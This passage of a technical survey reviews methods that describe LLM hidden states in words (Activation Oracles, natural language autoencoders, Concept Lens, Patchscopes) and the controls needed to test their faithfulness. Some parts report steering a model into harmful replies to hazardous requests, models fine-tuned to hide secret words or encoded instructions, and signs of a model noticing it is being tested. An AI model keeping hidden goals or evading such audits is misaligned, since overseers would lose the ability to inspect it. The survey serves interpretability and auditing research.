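The trained weights $\theta$ are low-rank additions to the copy's matrices, a technique called LoRA. The data consist of 16,732 examples covering personas, goals and information given in the prompt.

If a decoding model receives the states of the instruction's own tokens, it can rely on traces of the word "pirate" that remain in them. Pan and colleagues therefore withhold these states in some examples and provide only those from the question about the sky. Any information about pirates in the question's states must have arrived through attention.

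However, the labels describe the instruction, not the state. If the inspected model ignored the instruction, training would still reward the answer "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues noticed that the model didn't always follow its instructions, so they emphasized the instructions more and had a more capable model write the conversations. The text then fits the label better, but the inspected model is processing replies it might not have written itself.

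In one test, a hidden system prompt told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play a famous person. The decoding model received only the states of the user's messages, and GPT-4 matched its answer to one of 25 names. The decoding model identified every persona on an easy list and 92% on a harder list of scientists. SelfIE scored more than 75 percentage points lower on both lists. The user's messages were the same for every persona, so their wording couldn't have revealed the answer. Because the system prompt contained the name, the test shows that the states carried information from elsewhere in the input, but not that they revealed anything absent from the full input.

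Pan and colleagues also repeated six of the attribute tasks from *Patchscopes*. Averaged over the first 15 layers, their method scored 70%, Patchscopes 32% and linear probes 38%. The probe scores are a weaker comparison because they were copied from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, whose probes read GPT-J, not Llama. Pan and colleagues' method also receives the states of a whole phrase, while Patchscopes receives only one state. Li and colleagues later found that an untrained model that saw only the text did about as well as the trained one. For each source layer, however, the trained model gets only one attempt, whereas Patchscopes often gets one for every insertion layer.

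Pan and colleagues also used the decoding model to steer the inspected model, as further evidence that the decoding model's answers aren't invented. They calculated how the states would have to change to make the decoding model more likely to give a chosen answer, and adjusted the inspected model's weights accordingly. The inspected model gave no harmful replies to plain requests for hazardous information, but it gave harmful replies to all 30 requests after being steered towards personas such as a rogue chemist. The decoding model is therefore sensitive to directions that affect behaviour, but its descriptions of unaltered states could still be wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may hallucinate because nobody knows the true content of a state.

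### Activation Oracles and facts missing from the input

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extend this approach to about a million training examples. An Activation Oracle is a trained copy of the inspected model that accepts one state or many, from different layers, together with any question. Each state $h$ goes to a placeholder in the question, after the second layer. It doesn't replace the placeholder's own state $\bar h_i$ but is added to it at the same length:

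$$\bar h_i \leftarrow \bar h_i + \lVert \bar h_i\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

When Karvonen and colleagues replaced the placeholder's state instead of adding to it, as Pan and colleagues had done, the original states at those positions grew 100,000-fold during training. Addition leaves the placeholder's state in the sum, but a trained model can learn to discount it. The formula keeps only the direction of $h$, not its length.

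The training data come from three tasks:

| Task | Examples | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | answers from Pan and colleagues' data |
| Yes/no questions about a text | 336,000 | labels from seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | the tokens just before or after the states |

Context prediction needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as much data as they like. But predicting the preceding tokens teaches the oracle to reconstruct the input text, and it could then answer many questions from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a confound that makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper proposes better conversational data, states from more layers and positions, and text written by the inspected model.

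Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on facts that the input text doesn't contain. The oracles were trained only on states from the original model but read states from fine-tuned copies of it. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best prompting method on only two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

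Another test used 100 fictional people with randomly shuffled favourite foods, sports and other attributes. The researchers fine-tuned models on these people's biographies and gave the oracle only the states from "My name is" and a person's name. Untrained copies of the open models answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and fully trained oracles about 14%. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute value, so always naming a common answer would score roughly 5%. The oracle had never learned these biographies, so a score clearly above 5% suggests that some of the information came from the states.

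The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of these questions in open-ended form, but only about 55% in yes/no form, where guessing gives 50%. On the yes/no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the models they were reading. The decoding model had been trained on 336,000 yes/no questions, so here it seems to contribute the ability to answer in that format rather than the facts.

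Oracles can also describe the difference between two states, although they were never trained on differences. Karvonen and colleagues took a model and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, ran both on the same harmless request for a joke, and gave the oracle the differences between their states. An auditing agent that received the oracle's descriptions could usually identify the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent did about as well with an earlier method, which had needed around 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength.

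More varied data also made training more stable. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts recognised a user's gender 91% of the time at its best learning rate, but only 65% at the second best. An oracle trained on the full mixture was much less sensitive to the learning rate. Adding context prediction improved most scores even when the total was fixed at 400,000 examples. None of the training taught the oracle to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

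### Descriptions that have to rebuild the state

The first two methods learn from questions that have known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the state itself as the target. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, each built from the inspected model. The verbalizer receives a state in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor consists of the model's first $\ell$ layers. It reads only the description and applies a trained affine map to its last state to produce a vector $\hat h$. Training minimizes

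$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \hat h(z)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

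where $\bar h$ is the average state here. Always returning that average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the state and its reconstruction both have length 1, the squared error equals $2(1-\cos)$, so training rewards a reconstruction that points in the right direction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the reward in this form.

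When both parts started as plain copies of the model, training was unstable and the verbalizer produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer to turn hidden states into Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This step gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6 to 0.8, while a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries. The final objective is unsupervised, but the verbalizer starts as a summarizer of input text and gets its readable style from another model.

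### How a false description can score well

The reconstruction score compares vectors and never checks whether a description is true. Suppose that the verbalizer writes "Milan" whenever the state stands for Rome and "Rome" whenever it stands for Milan. If the reconstructor has learned the same exchange, it rebuilds every state correctly from a false description. More generally, let $\pi$ be any one-to-one relabelling of the descriptions. If the verbalizer writes $\pi(z)$ instead of $z$ and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, then

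$$\hat h\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = \hat h(z),$$

and the score stays the same.

Such a complete exchange is unlikely in practice. The reconstructor starts from the inspected model's own weights, so the word "Milan" already produces states related to Milan, and the KL penalty discourages private codes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) stresses that these safeguards, not the reconstruction objective, keep the descriptions readable. A good reconstruction score shows that a description contains enough information to identify the state, but not that it describes the state correctly.

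Wrong details are a more common problem. When a text refers to a dynasty, the verbalizer's description may include a king whom the text doesn't mention. Suppose that 80% of the states' variance depends on broad themes such as the dynasty and 20% on details such as names. If the reconstructor ignores names, a description with the right dynasty and the wrong king still scores 0.8, the highest score these autoencoders reach. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right even when their details are false, and that claims are more often true when they are repeated at several neighbouring tokens.

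A description could also score well by copying the input text. The reconstructor contains the layers that originally computed the state, so it could largely repeat the computation if given that text. The description would be accurate, but a reader would learn nothing from it that wasn't already in the prompt.

The objective also rewards describing whatever varies most, whether or not later layers use it. In the earlier toy example, the third entry of $(2,1,5)$ had no effect on the output. If that entry varied from text to text, describing it would still reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error, even though preserving it would not help the tuned lens predict the model's output.

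In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how far reconstruction and usefulness diverge. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them along the way. Results on all the tests improved strongly in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at conveying when a book was written and which techniques the model might be using on mathematics problems. Recovery of secret words kept improving for most of the training. Anthropic's general introduction, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, says that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves, which fits the first 100 steps better than the later ones.

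### Testing the descriptions independently

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples by other means. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", rebuilt a state from each version and added the difference to the model's state:

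$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat h(z_{\text{edited}})-\hat h(z)}{\lVert \hat h(z_{\text{edited}})-\hat h(z)\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. The description also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt, so an edit can work even when parts of the description are false. Šekrst and Geld object that, in a similar experiment, the added vector contains whatever the researchers changed in the description, so steering with it may work much like adding an instruction to the prompt.

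Evidence from outside the autoencoder is more convincing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. The faulty data explain the behaviour without relying on the autoencoder, though they don't prove every statement in the descriptions.

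Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check. Descriptions were more likely to mention that the model was being tested when the prompts came from evaluations than when they came from real conversations, and less likely to do so after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the results would be the same if the hidden state only represented how artificial a prompt looks.

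Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book, and gave it either the text or descriptions of four to eight hidden states from that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions must therefore make something explicit that the model can't report from the text directly. The information was still in the text, since the much stronger Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone.

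They also tried to reduce false claims by using another language model as a judge, rewarding statements it could verify and penalizing those it could refute. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it only for the last fifty steps made the claims considerably more accurate, with no marked loss on most other tests. The judge's assessments then become another outside influence on what the verbalizer writes.

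Like oracles, autoencoders can be used on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found little loss of explained variance after light fine-tuning. The descriptions may still leave out what changed, because a small change to the states has little effect on explained variance whether or not the descriptions mention it.

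### Proposing a concept and scoring it separately

Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, keeps the inspected model frozen and separates finding a phrase from testing it against the hidden state. Suppose the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should work out "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but the J-lens can only show "black".

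1. **Propose.** Take tokens such as "black" from the J-lens reading as possible first words. Give the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and let it complete the phrase.
2. **Represent.** Put each candidate $C$ into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." Average the states along that sentence, after subtracting their usual values, to get a vector $v_C$.
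3. **Score.** If necessary, convert $v_C$ to the layer under study. Then apply the Jacobian and the final normalization $N$ to both vectors and compare their directions:

$$G_C(h_\ell) = m\left\langle \frac{N(J_\ell v_C)}{\lVert N(J_\ell v_C)\rVert},\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\right\rangle.$$

The constant $m$ puts phrases on the same scale as single tokens, so that they can compete in one ranking.

The first step uses the input text. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the intended phrase in 89.9% of cases, so a fluent proposal is not evidence that the state contains the concept. The score depends only on how well the phrase's vector matches the state, not on how probable the model found the phrase.

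The test set had 2,400 prompts with an unstated intermediate concept, and the researchers ran it on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, the scoring step ranked it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, so most failures came from never proposing the right phrase. A concept counted as found if it reached the top ten at any of the middle layers, which inflates scores just as trying many insertion layers does with Patchscopes. But the researchers also applied the same rule to randomly shuffled rankings, which gives a suitable chance level.

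They also split single-token words such as "airport" in two and built vectors from the pieces. The closest of 500 J-lens vectors belonged to the original word at least 98% of the time, so the second step evidently preserves the meaning of a phrase. Swapping one concept's vector for another's also moved the models' answers in the expected direction. Even so, a high score on one prompt shows only that the state resembles the concept, and a state that represents something closely related might also score highly.

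### Compared with one affine map

The methods differ in what they add to the state:

| Method | What the researchers fit | What they fit it to | What else can supply content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | a matrix and an offset per layer | the model's own predictions | associations stored in the matrix |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning | low-rank changes to a language model | answers written by o1-preview | the decoding model's knowledge, the question |
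| Activation Oracles | mostly low-rank changes to a language model | answers, labels and nearby text | the decoding model's knowledge, the question |
| Natural language autoencoders | a verbalizer and a reconstructor | Claude's summaries, then the states | both models' knowledge |
| Concept Lens | averaging weights and other light calibration | J-lens vectors of single tokens | the input text, the model's knowledge |

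Unlike an affine map, a language model can compute XOR. If a state contains two entries $a$ and $b$ and someone asks a verbalizer whether they differ, it may answer correctly even if the inspected model never compares them. Ruling out that the verbalizer supplied the answer itself requires a control, such as intervening on the inspected model or testing facts that the decoding model doesn't know.

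A trained verbalizer can report a persona or a plan, even though no single row of $W_U$ represents either. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it can also improve on Patchscopes in early layers. Activation Oracles trained at 25%, 50% and 75% of a model's depth also worked at 33% and 66%, but did much worse at 0% and 10%. The states at those two depths contain less of the relevant information, and the oracles had never trained on them, so it is unclear which caused the low scores.

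Bazzani and Mossing found a related problem in an autoencoder trained on layer 24. It recovered six secret words more reliably from earlier layers than from layer 24. They gave the verbalizer the states from 28 layers at once, which improved its results on those words. The reconstructor still rebuilt only the layer 24 state, so training rewarded the verbalizer for describing information from other layers only when that information helped rebuild that state.

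## Whether a description comes from the hidden state or from the decoder

When a decoding model receives the hidden state for "Colosseum" and answers "Italy", the inspected model may have already retrieved the country. Otherwise, the decoding model supplied it, either from its own knowledge of the landmark or by guessing from the question alone. Li and colleagues tried to separate these cases for Patchscopes and for Latent Interpretation Tuning, which trains a copy of the model to answer questions about inserted hidden states. They asked whether either method conveys privileged information, meaning facts about the inspected model that its input text alone doesn't reveal.

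### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues began with six attribute tasks from earlier studies of both methods. For a baseline, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the input text and the question in ordinary words, without the hidden states. The verbalizers' scores are averages over source layers 1 to 15.

| Task | Text only | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
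| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

With Ministral-8B, a model from another developer, the averages were 0.68, 0.61 and 0.27. With Llama, the trained verbalizer did significantly better than the text-only model on both athlete tasks. Part of that lead may come from the scoring rule, which counts an answer only if it appears within the first 20 tokens. A chat model that starts with a polite preamble can use up those tokens before it answers, while the verbalizer has learned to answer briefly.

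The verbalizer had access to the text only through the states, so the equal averages don't mean that it ignored them. But the text-only model has the same weights as the inspected model and so contains the same information about currencies. These tasks therefore can't show which of the two models retrieved the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the tasks show at most whether information about the input remains in the states.

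### Rebuilding the input first

A decoding model can look up the answers itself only if the states reveal enough of the text. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 states. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

Reconstruction from the states of all tokens was nearly perfect, with a BLEU score of 95. With only the last token's state, the best score was 13. Reconstructions from the last token often kept the sentence's structure but got the names wrong, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

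An ordinary Llama model then received the rebuilt texts together with the questions. Its average score was 0.64 with texts rebuilt from all states, the same as Latent Interpretation Tuning, and about 0.31 with texts rebuilt from a single state by the better reconstruction model. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 when any insertion layer could supply the answer, but about 0.10 with one source layer and one insertion layer.

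So a decoder could do well on these tasks by recovering the input text and answering from it, though that doesn't prove that verbalizers work this way. A state can preserve the whole input and also contain facts that the model has added, and a successful reconstruction doesn't show whether those added facts are there.

### Facts that only the inspected model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues made up 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the inspected model, but not the decoding model, on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. Then they ran the inspected model on "My name is" followed by one of their names and asked the verbalizers about the resulting states.

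The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the stereotyped version, the attributes match stereotypes about the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the same attributes among the people. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

| Version | Question | Text only | Patchscopes | Latent Interpretation Tuning |
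|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Stereotyped | board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | board game | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | all six | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbalizer evidently scored 0.72 by guessing the country from the name. Li and colleagues gave it states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts and compared its answers with the stereotyped countries. The answers matched those countries 94% of the time, but matched what the inspected model had learned only 3% of the time.

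Patchscopes' score of 0.27 on shuffled board games has a similar explanation. Patchscopes is counted as correct if any of 32 insertion layers produces the right answer, so Li and colleagues also gave a text-only model 32 attempts per question. The text-only model scored 0.19 on both board games and sports, compared with 0.27 and 0.24 for Patchscopes, and both methods scored zero on food. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of 0.05 to 0.08 to the text-only model's longer answers.

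The zeros on the fantasy version could come from either the hidden state or the decoder. When prompted with phrases such as "x is from", the fine-tuned model completed 86% of the countries and 50% of the board games correctly, so it had learned many of the facts. But it may look up a person's country only when it needs it to continue the text, which it doesn't after "My name is Gravos Brixuna", or only in layers above the fifteenth. The state would then identify the person without containing "Veloria", and the decoder would not be wrong to leave it out. Alternatively, the state might contain "Veloria", but a decoder that has never encountered the word might be unable to spell it out.

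In another experiment with the shuffled version, accuracy depended heavily on the decoding model. Li and colleagues inserted states from the first ten layers into a prompt that asked for a description of the person. When an ordinary Llama decoded the states, 1% to 3% of the answers were correct, whether or not the inspected model had learned the shuffled facts. When the fine-tuned model decoded its own states, 19% to 35% were correct. The early states therefore seem to identify the person, and a decoder that knows the facts can supply the rest. Li and colleagues consider this unfaithful because the knowledge comes from the decoder. But when a model decodes its own states, the inspected model has that knowledge too. The result is then evidence of what the inspected model could do with the state, though not of what the state already contained.

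In one test, a fact did pass to a decoder that lacked it. The source prompt listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is", and the decoder had learned only the stereotyped facts. The decoder never gave a full name, but it gave part of the right name in 3% of cases at layer 20 and 14% at layer 31, compared with 0% when the inspected model hadn't learned the shuffled facts either. The inspected model was about to output the first name, so a late state already contained that token and needed almost no further processing. Li and colleagues note that the logit lens would be simpler here.

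### Facts that only the decoder has learned

Li and colleagues also tested whether a decoder gives answers from its own training when the inspected model hasn't learned them. They made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained the inspected model on all 200 people and the decoder on 160 of them. After testing this pair on the remaining 40 people, they replaced the inspected model with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on any of the names.

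| Attribute | Patchscopes, both trained | Patchscopes, only decoder trained | Latent Interpretation Tuning, both trained | Latent Interpretation Tuning, only decoder trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
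| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

They argue that a faithful decoder would have scored zero once the inspected model knew nothing, so the decoder must have answered from its own knowledge. But guessing alone would score above zero. With ten equally common answers, a guess is right 10% of the time, and if some answers are more common than others, always naming the most common one does better. A country score of 0.12 is close to what guessing would score, and 0.24 is unremarkable for a method with 32 attempts.

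Countries are also a poor test because the models had mostly failed to learn them in training. When asked directly about people from their training data, the inspected model recalled 20% of the countries and the decoding model 14%, while both recalled 97% of the sports.

That 97% makes it doubtful that the decoder was recalling individual people. Li and colleagues say the decoding model had information about the names in the second condition. If it could have identified each person from the hidden states, it should have named nearly every sport, but the two methods scored 35% and 26%. The decoder may have learned little more than which invented words count as sports, and picked among them. One could test this by scoring each answer against the attributes of a different, randomly chosen person, since an unchanged score would mean the decoder was guessing.

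The scores in the two conditions are so similar that the high ones aren't evidence that the facts were read from the hidden states. Patchscopes scored 0.35 when both models had been trained, and 0.37 when it read from a model that didn't have the facts. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the decoder may have known the people in one condition and not in the other.

A linear probe on the same states could have shown whether they contained the facts. Since the attributes were arbitrary, a probe can't work out a new person's favourite sport from the name, so it can succeed only if the state contains the sport. Li and colleagues' probes averaged 0.25, and they consider it more likely than not that this information came from the states. However, the probes had only 160 people to learn from, and each state had 4,096 entries. A score so close to guessing is equally consistent with the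 probes having too little data and with the model not having retrieved the facts.

The study shows that high scores on the older tasks are possible without privileged information, but the verbalizers' failures on PersonaQA don't prove that they can't convey such information. Activation Oracles, which train on far more varied data, later did better than text-only models on shuffled attributes.

### Different runs, different wordings

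Some of the scores also depend on how the code runs. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 on the six attribute tasks when Li and colleagues ran each combination of input and layer on a separate graphics card, but 0.49 when the released code ran the same combinations one after another. They attribute the change to non-determinism, small differences in computation that can alter the generated text.

Random variation should raise some scores and lower others, though, and all six rose, by 6 to 14 points. That suggests a systematic difference between the two runs. Patchscopes scores below the text-only baseline in both runs, but an 11-point shift from rerunning a method is larger than many of the gaps that studies report between methods.

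The wording of the question also affects the answer. In one example, the source text mentioned a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the question was about the currency. When the question tentatively suggested the forint, the trained verbalizer answered that it was the New Zealand dollar. When the question stated that it must be the shekel, the verbalizer answered that it was the shekel. Seemingly harmless rewordings lowered the verbalizer's average score by 0.044, and on the food task one cut the score by as much as 60%.

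String matching can produce false positives. In Li and colleagues' tests with Ministral, Patchscopes scored slightly above zero on the fantasy dataset because the answer happened to occur inside a longer word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which "leafy" counts as a match for "leaf".

### Purple broccoli

PersonaQA concerns facts learned in training, while *Faithful-Patchscopes* studies how a decoder's learned associations can also override information in the source prompt. Its source prompts contradict familiar associations, as in "Here is a purple broccoli". The hidden state of "broccoli" is then patched into the inspection prompt "The color of x is green or purple?", and only "purple" counts as correct.

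The researchers took 1,146 nouns and found the two colours that appear most often with each one in a large sample of web text. They then asked each model which of the two was the noun's usual colour, once with the options in each order. Nouns for which the model chose the more common colour both times form the biased set, which ranges from 166 nouns for Llama2-7b to 516 for Qwen3-4b. Smaller sets cover gender, culture and age.

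Patchscopes gave the colour from the source prompt less often for biased nouns than for the others. The drop averaged 18.84% over four models and ranged from 11.84% to 28.47%. Since the source prompts have the same form for both sets of nouns, the difference suggests that the model's learned associations affect the answers.

To correct for this, the researchers devised BALOR, which runs a second prompt alongside the patched one. In the second prompt, the ordinary word "broccoli" takes the place of the inserted state, so its logits $z^*$ reflect only what the model expects of broccoli. If $z$ stands for the logits with the inserted state, BALOR chooses the next token from

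$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^*\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Here is an invented example with $\alpha = 1$:

| | Logit for green | Logit for purple | Probability of purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the inserted state | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| With the ordinary word | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| After the correction | 3 | 4 | 73% |

The inserted state made "purple" more likely than usual but not likely enough to win. The correction amplifies that change.

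On biased colour questions, the more stable version of BALOR raised the share of correct answers in every model:

| Model | Patchscopes | With BALOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 37% | 49% |
| Llama3.2-1b | 39% | 72% |
| Llama3-8b | 23% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4b | 48% | 73% |

The largest gain is 33 percentage points, which the abstract describes as a relative improvement of 33%. Instructing the model to ignore outside knowledge helped in some cases and hurt in others.

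A random choice between two colours would be right half the time, so BALOR brings Llama2-7b only to chance. The test itself is also flawed, because the correct answer is always the less expected one. Suppose the insertion destroys all the colour information in the state, and "green" and "purple" both get a logit of 1. With the same expectations as before, the corrected logits are $2-3=-1$ for green and $2-0=2$ for purple. BALOR gives "purple" a probability of 95%, although the state contained nothing about colour.

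The reported gains may therefore come partly from reading the hidden state more accurately and partly from a push towards unusual answers. Adding prompts such as "Here is a green broccoli" would help separate the two, since a faithful method should answer "green". Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, addresses the same bias by scoring candidate phrases against the original state.

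### Tests and replies from 2026

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda applied several controls to Activation Oracles in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They gave the reasoning model Qwen3-32B problems in two versions, one complete and one lacking a necessary number. They collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred word for word in its answers to both versions. They then gave the oracle the hidden states for each fragment from each version and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases.

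This suggests that the oracle relied on the words and not on the rest of the state. But the states might not have differed in the relevant way at those tokens, which a probe could have helped to check.

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed those that another language model could infer from the preceding text, about 5% of all answers remained, or roughly 100 out of 2,300. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more with no states inserted than with real ones. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, and its extra training seems to have weakened the censorship, so those facts came from the oracle itself.

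The oracle did better when the inspected model was steered weakly towards talking like a pirate. It detected a change while the generated text was still almost the same as before, and a language model given only the text detected nothing unusual. The evidence must therefore have come from the hidden states.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* replies that some of the poor results come from the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy on one test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, was 0.50, the same as chance. But the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. The number of states also matters. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one state and 2.10 with the last 50, and the second score was above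 the text-only baseline.

The paper also introduces AObench, a set of tests designed so that recovering the nearby text isn't enough to do well. For training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and asks a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. Together with the paper's other changes, this raised the oracle's AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

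The paper also proposes sampling ten answers and keeping only those on which at least eight agree. For secret words, this retained 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the retained answers were correct, compared with 46.6% without the filter. But answers that come from the decoder's habits are also consistent. In Jakkli and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the oracle kept answering "10" and "12" whatever the true result was, and the filter could let such answers through.

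A stronger control keeps the text the same and changes the inspected model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three copies of the same model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. An unmodified verbalizer named the inspected copy's word at 12% to 25% of positions in the user's message, where all three copies had processed the same text. Recovering that text from the hidden state can't explain why the verbalizer named a different word for each copy.

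A decoder can also miss information that a hidden state contains. *When activation oracles learn not to read* trained oracles on top of models that had learned to keep a word secret. Such an oracle rarely recovered the secret word of the model it was built from. A failed readout may therefore reflect the decoder's training, so a second decoder is worth trying before concluding that a state lacks the information.

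*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports Anurin's finding that the released autoencoders mostly summarize their input. A description from one model's verbalizer remained useful to another model's reconstructor, although reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If a different model can use most of a description, most of it probably concerns the text rather than the inspected model.

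*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes AVPO, in which a verbalizer describes a hidden state without access to the question, and another model then answers from that description. If the answer is "Italy" and the description mentions only the Colosseum, a reader can tell that the answering model added the country. The verbalizer can still add facts that aren't in the hidden state.

### Controls for any verbalizer

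These studies suggest five checks that work with almost any verbalizer:

| Control | How to run it | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched placeholder | Ask the same question with no state inserted | The question and the decoder's habits are enough | The decoder may embellish a real state |
| Swapped states | Insert a state from a different prompt | Any state would give this answer | The state may only identify the topic |
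| Text-only baseline | Give the decoding model the source text in words | The text and the decoder's knowledge are enough | If the baseline succeeds, the state may still contain the answer |
| Facts known only to the inspected model | Fine-tune the inspected model on arbitrary facts, but not the decoder | The decoder already knew the answer | If the decoder fails, the model may not have retrieved the fact yet |
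| Ablation | Remove what the verbalizer described, then rerun the inspected model | The described information has no effect on the output | If nothing changes, other components may have compensated |

The controls need the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule as the verbalizer. For swapped states, the useful number is a difference. Let $P(a_i \mid h_j, q)$ be the probability that the verbalizer gives person $i$'s correct answer $a_i$ to the question $q$ when it receives person $j$'s state. With $n$ people, the state's contribution is

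$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[P(a_i \mid h_i, q) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} P(a_i \mid h_j, q)\Big].$$

Common answers and repeated guesses raise both terms of the score, so they largely cancel. A verbalizer that named the same sport for everyone would score exactly zero. But one that inferred the country from a stereotyped name would still score high, because the name differs between the states. The facts should therefore be arbitrary, and a second swap, between two models that have processed the same text, is more informative than a swap between two texts.

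Facts taught by fine-tuning are most useful when researchers train versions of both the inspected model and the decoder with and without them, which gives four combinations. The most important comparison keeps the decoder untrained on the facts and changes only whether the inspected model was trained on them. If the score rises when the inspected model has been trained on the facts, they must have come through the hidden states. If it doesn't, a probe on the same states or a prompt that explicitly calls for the fact can help show whether the inspected model had retrieved it.

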